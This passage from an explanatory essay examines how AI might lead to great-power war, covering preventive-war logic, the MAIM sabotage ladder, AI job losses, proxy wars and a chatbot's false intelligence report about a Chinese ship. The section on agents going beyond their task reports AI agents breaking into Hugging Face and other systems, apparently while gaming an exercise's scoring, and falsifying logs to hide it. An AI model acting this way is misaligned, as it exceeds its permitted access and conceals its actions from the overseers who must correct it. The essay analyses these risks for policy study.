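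If both sides could do this, striking first would become valuable. Suppose that in the $100 dispute, whoever attacks first wins 75 times out of 100. Each state could expect $55 from attacking first, and no split gives both of them that much. If the first attacker won only 65 times out of 100, each could expect $45, and a few splits would still give both at least that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage is ever large enough to rule out every settlement. He finds that even in July 1914, European leaders didn't think it was. He expects first-strike advantages to make war more likely mainly by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

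He also doubts that the weapons would work. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Patell and Guest likewise stress how much would have to go right for the attacker. If a country had 500 warheads and an attack destroyed 99 per cent of them, it could still fire five at the attacker's cities. This is a strong argument that an attack would fail, but it doesn't rule out a war, because a government that wrongly believes its missiles are about to become useless has the same reason to act early as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

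Other analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough, so that no lead lasts. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how quickly they copy it. Suppose, in the worked example where war does little damage, that A's chance of winning drops to 0.1 next year but returns to 0.5 the year after, because A has stolen B's technology. During its one strong year, B would be about to lose its advantage. Fighting would give it 8.9 and peace at most 5.59, so it would attack. A can foresee this, so it attacks now. Espionage prevents the war only if A copies the technology before B gains a large lead.

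### Would leaders believe the forecasts?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's AI programme. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless activity. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

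The worked example shows roughly how much doubt about a forecast reduces the risk of war. Suppose A thinks its chance may fall to 0.1 but may stay at 0.5. If the losses from war are 0.1, A fights once it puts the probability of the fall above about 14 per cent. If they are 3, it fights only above about 44 per cent. So when war would be very damaging, a government has to be fairly confident in an alarming forecast before it goes to war over it, and few forecasts about AI justify that much confidence.

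Political rhetoric could change this. In September 2026, President Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese leader who believed him would have reason to worry. Yet Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. They say the idea of a race comes mainly from American politicians, companies and commentators, and they fear that it could start one.

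### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. If power comes to depend on how many AI chips a country has, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, control of Taiwan will affect the future balance of power as well as national pride. Fearon mentions strategic territory as another source of commitment problems. A state that gives up such territory to keep the peace is less able to resist the next demand, so it may prefer to fight rather than give the territory up.

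An AI race would give China new reasons to move against Taiwan. If an American lead depended on Taiwanese factories, China could slow American progress by blockading the island, without attacking American territory. Restrictions on selling chips to China would also leave it with less to lose if a war destroyed the factories. The United States has repeatedly loosened those restrictions, however, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

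Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. That would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan, but it might also reduce American willingness to defend the island, and China could notice. Taiwan is the most likely place for fear about AI to contribute to a great-power war. The governments involved already have a dispute, armed forces nearby and plans for using them, so AI would only have to make an existing crisis harder to settle.

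### Threatening sabotage instead of war

Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could prevent war. They expect rivals to sabotage any great power's bid for dominance through AI, a prospect that should deter governments from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

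Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on a rival's AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres are hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a site that only runs consumer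 services.

In the worked example, sabotage lets A stop its chance of winning from falling, with little loss to itself, which removes the reason for a war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan against its critics. The plan would probably work best against a single enormous training project in a known place.

Other parts of the plan are weaker. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined rival. The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with. Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, because sabotage is easiest to get away with when the victim mistakes it for a software fault, but a threat deters only if the victim knows about it. If neither side backs down, the fourth and fifth steps are the war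 that the plan was meant to prevent.

Sabotage is least suited to stopping a shift in power that arises as a side effect. If a country's economy surges because thousands of companies deploy ordinary AI systems, a rival has no single project to disable. It would have to attack much of the country's computing industry, which that country's government would probably treat as an act of war.

### Could the leader promise to hold back?

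Patell and Guest look for a way to solve the commitment problem itself, asking whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead to destroy them as independent states. This is hard because a penalty for breaking that promise may seem large today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A new government may also have different intentions, and power may tempt even a restrained leader.

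Expensive gestures by the United States to prove its good intentions wouldn't help much, because an aggressive American government would be just as willing to spend the money. It would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war. A public promise works better because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. In Patell and Guest's basic model, such a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the worked example, B would gain 4.1 next year by breaking an agreement to split the prize evenly, so the penalty would have to be worth about four years of the entire prize. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for cheating an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

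The paper therefore considers heavier penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Alternatively, the United States could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. But an aggressive government might take the chips back by force or build new weapons without the restriction, and both sides would have a motive to fool the weapons' sensors. Patell and Guest consider these ideas far outside normal security policy. Their nearer-term suggestions include training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over first strikes, but they expect any single measure of this kind to be too weak.

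If a rival is certain that the United States both will gain a decisive lead and wants to exploit it, these promises will probably fail. Patell and Guest call that case challenging but don't rule out success. They are more optimistic if the rival is unsure, and the worked example supports them. Suppose war costs 3, so that A fights only if it sees more than a 44 per cent chance of being overpowered. If A thinks B has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the lead and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of exploiting it, the combined risk is 54 per cent and A fights. Measures that cut the chance of exploitation to 60 per cent would reduce the risk to 36 per cent, and A would keep the peace even though it still didn't trust B.

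AI might make such promises easier to check. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI inspector that would examine a rival's code on site and reveal only whether the rival had complied. They call this speculative. Patell and Guest add that a rival would also need to know that no hidden AI systems existed, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a data centre was not developing a forbidden weapon, but they could do little about a lead that came from ordinary companies using AI well, because those companies would not be breaking any agreement.

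## Could lost jobs, lost trust and small wars grow into a great-power war?

A preventive war starts because a government fears a rival's growing strength, but war could also develop more slowly, without any government thinking about its rival's AI. In this scenario, companies automate work to save money, causing job losses that their objectives don't account for. Unrest then topples weak governments or brings belligerent ones to power. Smaller states fall into civil war or attack each other, and great powers back opposite sides and eventually fight each other.

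### How much has AI disrupted work so far?

The clearest signs of disruption are among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This amounts to a fall of about 19 per cent in the exposed occupations relative to the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

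Companies are mostly hiring fewer beginners rather than firing more people. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, similarly found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there take longer to find new jobs.

AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the gap, which was 15 per cent in July 2025, has kept widening even though interest rates peaked long ago.

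Other researchers find that AI has had little or no effect on jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, expected the summer of 2026 to be the first in which AI might visibly hurt new graduates. But the graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, even when Fairlie and Wu counted those who wanted work but had not started looking. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

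Effects on the whole economy are small. The Richmond Fed, another regional branch of the American central bank, attributes at most a third of the recent fall in job-finding to workers in highly exposed occupations. The Dallas Fed notes that workers aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 per cent of the labour force, so their troubles explain little of the rise in total unemployment. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 120,136 of the job cuts they announced between January and September 2026. That is a fifth of all announced cuts but less than one American job in a thousand. Some employers may also be using AI as an excuse.

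Forecasts are higher. The same article reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of American workers over ten years, or perhaps faster in a recession. Many of them would find other work. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses below 2 to 4 per cent of jobs in five years. By comparison, American unemployment rose to about 25 per cent within four years in the Great Depression.

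Fear of losing work to AI is more widespread than actual job losses. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 16 per cent of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs to AI within a year, and another 40 per cent were somewhat concerned. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) also reports that employers in the survey who used AI were over three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff.

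### Do economic shocks cause civil wars?

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but war also makes countries poor, so the correlation doesn't show whether poverty causes war. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to separate the two effects. Civil war doesn't affect rainfall, but drought shrinks economies that depend on rain-fed farming. If conflict becomes more likely after low rainfall has reduced growth, the lower growth is probably the reason.

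Miguel and colleagues studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 and counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting killed at least 25 people in a country. Countries were in conflict in 27 per cent of the country-years studied. A fall in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that armed groups recruit more easily when young men can't earn a living, especially where the state is too weak to stop them.

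In a comment titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2011) objected to that paper's use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. If a region gets its normal 1,000 millimetres of rain one year, 1,300 the next and 1,000 the year after, rainfall in the last year is down by 23 per cent, but there has been no drought. When Ciccone looked at the amount of rain instead, he found more conflict two years after wet years and no significant increase after dry ones. In data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

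*Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel and Satyanath, 2011) replied by repeating the original analysis with the amount of rain. The estimated effect of a five-point fall in growth dropped from nearly 13 percentage points to 9.5, which was on the edge of statistical significance. It also found that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so the method can't explain more recent wars.

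Studies of export prices disagree too. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that price shocks, even large ones in high-risk countries, had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. But *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about the outbreak of civil wars, partly by keeping each country's mix of exports fixed when calculating the shocks. The type of export may also matter. In Colombia, violence increased in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, but it increased in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose, probably because there was more to steal.

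All of this is weak evidence about rich countries. Miguel and colleagues warn that their method does not work outside Africa, because rainfall doesn't reliably affect growth in industrial economies. The mechanism they propose also fits rich countries poorly, since an unemployed programmer in Ohio can claim benefits, has no nearby militia offering better pay, and lives under a government with a powerful army. The findings matter more if AI hurts poorer countries, for example by replacing the call centres and office services that some of them sell abroad. If that led to a civil war, the war would be a side effect of decisions by companies in distant countries.

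### What happens in rich countries?

Economic pain in richer countries has more often led to protests and votes for extremists than to civil war. The economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth compared government budgets with the number of riots, general strikes, demonstrations, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.5 such incidents a year when spending was rising, but more than three when governments cut spending by at least 5 per cent of GDP. Recessions alone did not explain the difference.

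Germany in the Depression is the closest historical case to the whole chain from lost jobs to a great-power war. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were registered as unemployed. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and three colleagues compared about a thousand voting districts and found that the Nazis gained more where spending cuts and tax rises hit harder. A one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a rise of 2 to 5 percentage points in the Nazi vote share. Unemployed people more often turned to the Communists, so the Nazis seem to have gained votes from people who still had something to lose.

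The same Depression had a very different political result in the United States, where unemployment was about as bad but voters chose Franklin Roosevelt. Germans also resented their recent defeat, and conservative politicians helped Hitler into office. He started the war six years later, for his own reasons. So mass unemployment can help a warlike party to power, but nobody could have predicted the war from the unemployment figures.

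Automation also differs from a depression because it increases what an economy can produce. A government that could tax the companies that gained would therefore have more to share with people who lost their jobs. The German evidence suggests that the government's decision whether to share could matter as much as the job losses.

### Would a government in trouble start a war?

According to the theory of diversionary war, leaders start conflicts abroad to distract people from problems at home. War can make a leader popular. George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89 per cent during the Gulf War in 1991, though he lost the 1992 election over the economy.

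The standard example of a government starting a war to distract people from problems at home is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, days after large protests in Buenos Aires. But the political scientist Taylor Fravel argues in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) that the generals acted mainly because they feared losing their chance to gain the islands. He also finds little evidence that Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 to distract from domestic problems.

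Statistical studies disagree about whether trouble at home makes governments more likely to start conflicts. John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir found that between 1921 and 2001, slow growth made democracies more likely to start a deadly military dispute but had no such effect on autocracies. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Unrest can also make a government more accommodating. In an earlier study, Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, though not in the dispute over Taiwan. He argues that trouble at home, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959, best explains these compromises.

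Even if the theory is partly true, it gives leaders little reason to attack a nuclear and so more dangerous power. A leader who wants public support needs a quick victory, so a weaker neighbour makes a better target. Diversion is therefore more likely to cause more small wars than to start a great-power war directly.

### Does bad information make leaders more warlike?

Lost trust could make war more likely even if nobody loses a job. As in Fearon's $100 example, two sides that are both sure of winning can't agree on a settlement. In a mathematical model published in 2025, Petros Sekeris shows that propaganda can create this kind of disagreement between two populations.

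There is less evidence from real conflicts. Research has linked disinformation on social media to political polarisation and domestic terrorism, but those are conflicts within countries. False information can also push people towards peace. X's ranked feed made users more favourable to the Kremlin, which, if anything, would make them less willing to support a war against Russia. People who distrust their own government may also refuse to fight for it.

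Leaders have intelligence services and don't have to believe what their citizens read. A misinformed public is most dangerous to peace when a leader needs its approval to back down. Bad information then makes compromise harder, whether or not it makes anyone more aggressive.

### From small wars to a large one

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether smaller wars could become a route to a great-power war as AI advances. They include civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers support the fighters) and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They use two models. Model A follows a single war as it escalates:

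risk = (rate of smaller wars) × (rate of great-power involvement) × (rate of escalation) × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers on these parameters, but invented ones show how the model works:

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller wars that start each year | 5 | 5 |
| Share in which great powers back opposite sides | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share of those that create pressure to escalate | 0.1 | 0.15 |
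| Share of those that governments fail to calm down | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Expected great-power wars a year | 0.005 | 0.0225 |

The risk of a great-power war rises from one in 200 years to one in 44, although no single parameter more than doubles. The share of wars that draw in great powers rises by half, as does the share of those that create pressure to escalate. The largest change is in governments' success rate, which falls from 95 to 90 per cent, doubling the failure rate. Lost jobs would affect the number of wars in the first row, and if they caused one extra war a year, the risk would rise by a fifth.

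Model B covers the way that many smaller wars can worsen relations between great powers, even if none of them escalates:

risk = (instability effect of smaller wars) × (usual rate of great-power crises) × (rate at which crises become wars)

The instability effect is a multiplier. A value of 1 means smaller wars make no difference, and a value of 1.5 means they raise the risk by half. Kempkey and colleagues try to estimate only this multiplier and take the other two parameters as given. The difference between Models A and B matters for policy because diplomats can reduce the risk in Model A by managing a particular war, while Model B may call for arms control or stronger alliances.

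The paper describes three pathways to a great-power war, one of which involves proxy wars and alliances. For instance, a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger the American treaty to defend the Philippines. In Sudan's civil war, at least six foreign states are supporting sides. AI-enabled weapons could make such support cheaper and easier to deny, and autonomous ones might hit a great power's forces by mistake. Kempkey and colleagues think this pathway is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of a great-power war, though possibly by only a little.

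Relations between states could also worsen gradually. Military governments in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, have expelled French troops and turned to Russia, and Armenia has moved from Russia towards the West. New alliances come with untested promises, which rivals may probe. Wars also get people used to practices that no treaty yet limits, such as using autonomous weapons or flooding a country with fake videos. In 2024, there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

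The remaining pathway to a great-power war is an arms race driven by battlefield testing. In Ukraine, an AI system that scans drone footage flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the development of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, because cheap drones have so far helped defenders in Ukraine by inflicting ruinously heavy losses on massed tank attacks.

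Five variables recur across the pathways:

- the quality of the information available to governments and the public
- the time leaders have to make decisions
- how threatened great powers feel
- how far AI capabilities spread
- how much the norms that restrain states weaken

Kempkey and colleagues recommend starting with these, because improving one could reduce several risks. They also warn that pathways with a shared cause could lead to double counting. All the pathways depend on smaller states and armed groups getting capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

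The paper's most important caveat is that it judges only the direction of each effect, not the size, so an increase it calls "likely" could still be tiny. This weakens its main conclusion. The paper aims to test whether smaller wars are within a factor of ten of direct great-power conflict in importance, and it finds the view that they matter much less "poorly supported". But without estimates of size, its evidence can't show that they matter nearly as much either.

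### Why the Cold War's proxy wars stayed limited

The Cold War is the best test of these pathways. The United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides in dozens of wars, and none became a direct war between them. The record is less reassuring if China counts as a great power, because a war between two Korean governments drew in Chinese and American armies, which fought each other from 1950 to 1953. Some historians of war classify that as a great-power war, but it did not spread beyond Korea or become nuclear.

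Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers avoided war by managing a high risk of it, sometimes only narrowly. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and in 1973 a war between Israel and its neighbours led the United States to put its forces on a higher nuclear alert. In 24 of 58 historical cases, a great power's promise to defend an ally failed to stop an attacker from escalating.

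These cases show that there was a danger of escalation, but not how large it was. The absence of a superpower war only rules out a high rate of escalation. If each of 40 proxy wars had had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would have been a 45 per cent chance that none did. At 10 per cent each, that chance would have been about 1.5 per cent.

The risk now depends on whether the same restraints would survive. Kempkey and colleagues list direct communication between the superpowers, hours in which to decide, loose control over proxies, and a shared understanding of what might trigger a nuclear war. AI could reduce the time for decisions and make messages harder to trust, but better early warning could help leaders avoid mistakes. Great powers also still have their strongest reason for restraint, their opponents' nuclear weapons. Russia and the countries arming Ukraine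 have avoided fighting each other directly for years, even though the war is much larger than most Cold War proxy conflicts.

### Could unrest make the world safer?

Unrest might also reduce the danger by slowing AI development. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that rapid job losses could unite workers across borders behind an international ban on the most advanced AI research. Companies can describe an accident as a fault they will fix, but they can't easily explain away mass unemployment. Unions and small businesses might then join a cause that now interests few people outside AI safety. Sterri and Skjelbred even suggest that opposing policies that soften the impact of automation may help in the short run.

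The plan's proponents raise serious objections to it themselves. Unemployed experts might help people misuse AI. Economic insecurity could bring authoritarian governments to power, making a global ban harder to agree on, and could increase tension between states and the risk of nuclear war. The proponents reply that slowing automation beforehand would win little public support and would leave companies free to develop more dangerous systems in private.

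The plan depends on a fast shock. Sterri and Skjelbred expect gradual displacement to divide workers, because people who lose out one at a time may blame themselves for not learning new skills. The American data so far look more like this slow version, with fewer jobs for beginners but no comparable losses among older workers. A shock large enough to produce a worldwide movement would also be large enough to bring on the dangers the philosophers describe, and governments would have to negotiate the ban while those dangers were growing.

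## Could an AI's mistake or unauthorised act start a war nobody chose?

Two countries can come close to war through an error, even when neither government wants to fight. Political scientists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows because somebody misreads a situation, without anyone deciding to widen it. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo may have brought the United States close to such a clash with China.

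### The Chinese ship

During the war between the United States and Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN in September. The summaries of their story in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* give this sequence:

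1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to examine the intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.
3. The analyst missed the error and used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
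4. Commanders took the report for ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials read the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship sailed on.

The story relies on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described armed personnel preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, gave no immediate reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).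 The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one unnamed source's opinion.

The false report was not strictly a side effect, because the chatbot was not pursuing a plan that involved the ship. It got a fact wrong, as the self-driving cars in Boston did when they stopped for seagulls. The case still shows how far an AI error can spread through an army before anyone checks it. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because people are more likely to question rough notes than a report in the standard format, which looks as if its author has already checked the facts.

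AI also lets analysts examine far more ships, which multiplies false alarms. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot catches all of these but wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. If analysts check 100,000 ships, they will get 10 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that American forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI.

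### Would a boarding have meant war?

Similar mistakes by the United States have not led to war with China. In 1993, American officials were sure that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. The United States apologised and paid compensation.

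Other mistakes have helped to start wars. When the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, newspapers and politicians blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A later US Navy investigation concluded that a fire on board had probably caused the explosion. In August 1964, sailors on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin misread their radar and sonar and reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress authorised him to use force within three days.

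War was already likely in both cases. Many American politicians wanted to fight Spain before the *Maine* exploded, and Johnson's advisers had drafted a resolution for Congress months before the supposed attack. Both opponents were also much weaker than the United States. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars never start by accident, and that only their length and bloodiness are unintended. That may be too strong, but leaders still have to decide to fight over an incident. They have more reason to check the facts before deciding when the opponent has nuclear weapons. A false report about a ship would be most dangerous if it reached leaders who already expected a war.

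### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems have produced worse errors than the one about the ship, and people caught those too. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. But officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and recognised the alarm as false within minutes.

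On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellites were new and unreliable. Radar on the ground found nothing, and investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Any decision to retaliate would have been up to Petrov's superiors, so historians disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war.

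The most reliable check in both cases was a second source of evidence. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a single AI system interprets the data from both, one misreading could set off both alarms, and this could happen as often as one day in 1,000. Something like this happened with the ship. The chatbot drew on public and secret sources, but commanders received only its conclusion, so they couldn't see whether the sources agreed.

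Errors were also easier to catch when they looked strange. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American screens show missile counts that kept changing and differed between command posts, so officers soon suspected the computers. A chatbot's error is harder to notice because it comes in fluent, consistent prose. Warning crews also had practice in doubting their machines. Kempkey and colleagues report American false alarms that averaged 144 a year.

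AI could also strengthen these checks. A system trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight in 1983, and a second program could have compared the analyst's report with the manifest. Officers would still need access to the original evidence and time to examine it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, as Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts. That agreement protects the most dangerous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, but it did not cover an analyst's use of a chatbot in Hawaii.

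### Agents that go beyond their task

AI agents can cause an incident more directly, by breaking into computers. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

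These acts are much closer to side effects than the chatbot's error was. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise's scoring worked. Trying to exploit the scoring would be reward hacking, but the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, because the agents' task gave no weight to the company's security. An attack like this can happen without anyone wanting it, if breaking in looks useful for getting a better score.

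The falsified logs are more worrying. The controller that drained the reservoir did not hide the falling water level. Carlsmith thought such harm was manageable mainly because a system that isn't seeking power wouldn't resist correction. Agents that hide what they have done are resisting correction, even if only to finish a task.

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA named such events "SI control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits set by its operator. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. Their definition excludes agents that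 an attacker has tricked or tampered with, because those agents are following somebody's instructions.

### When would it look like an attack?

None of the known victims belonged to a rival of the United States. Hugging Face is an American company, Australia is an ally, and the other websites belonged to the American government. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, complains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war. Here is one possible scenario.

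An American company is training an agent on a hard software problem. The agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company to use its computers. The power company also supplies a naval base, and the Chinese and American navies are facing each other near Taiwan that week. Engineers in China trace the intrusion to a data centre in Virginia, whose owner also works for the Pentagon. They can't tell whether the intruder is taking computing power or preparing to black out the base.

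A break-in at a health portal looks like crime or curiosity, but one at a power grid or a missile warning system looks like preparation for war. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the American government listed attacks on its warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider a nuclear response. Spies and attackers often begin the same way, by getting into a network and staying there, so the victim has to guess what comes next.

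Existing tension affects that guess. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into hundreds of computers, including American military ones. Some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The FBI found the teenagers within weeks, before anyone retaliated. Without the tension over Iraq, officials would have had less reason to suspect a foreign government.

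Slow disclosure makes the other conditions more dangerous. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It therefore did not know it had anything to explain until a week after the attack ended, which is more than half the length of the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis.

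Any one incident is unlikely to start a crisis, because all of these conditions would have to occur together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that agents cause 50 serious break-ins a year, 2 per cent of them hit a sensitive target in a rival country, 5 per cent of those happen during a military crisis, and 20 per cent of those remain unexplained for a week. That would produce an average of one dangerous case every hundred years. If the spread of agents raised the number of break-ins to 5,000 a year, there would be one dangerous case a year, though even these would usually end without a war. The conditions may also reinforce each other, since a company has more to lose by confessing during a crisis.

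### How governments decide who did it

Investigators of a cyberattack have to find out which computers it came from, who was using them and who gave the order. Server records, the attackers' code and habits such as their working hours help identify the computers and the people using them. Finding out who gave the order usually takes spies or intercepted messages. A government must then decide how sure it needs to be before it accuses anyone, and whether the accusation would reveal its sources.

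Identifying who carried out a cyberattack often takes longer than a crisis would allow. After hackers crippled Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea publicly. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. Attackers also plant false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea used software designed to look North Korean.

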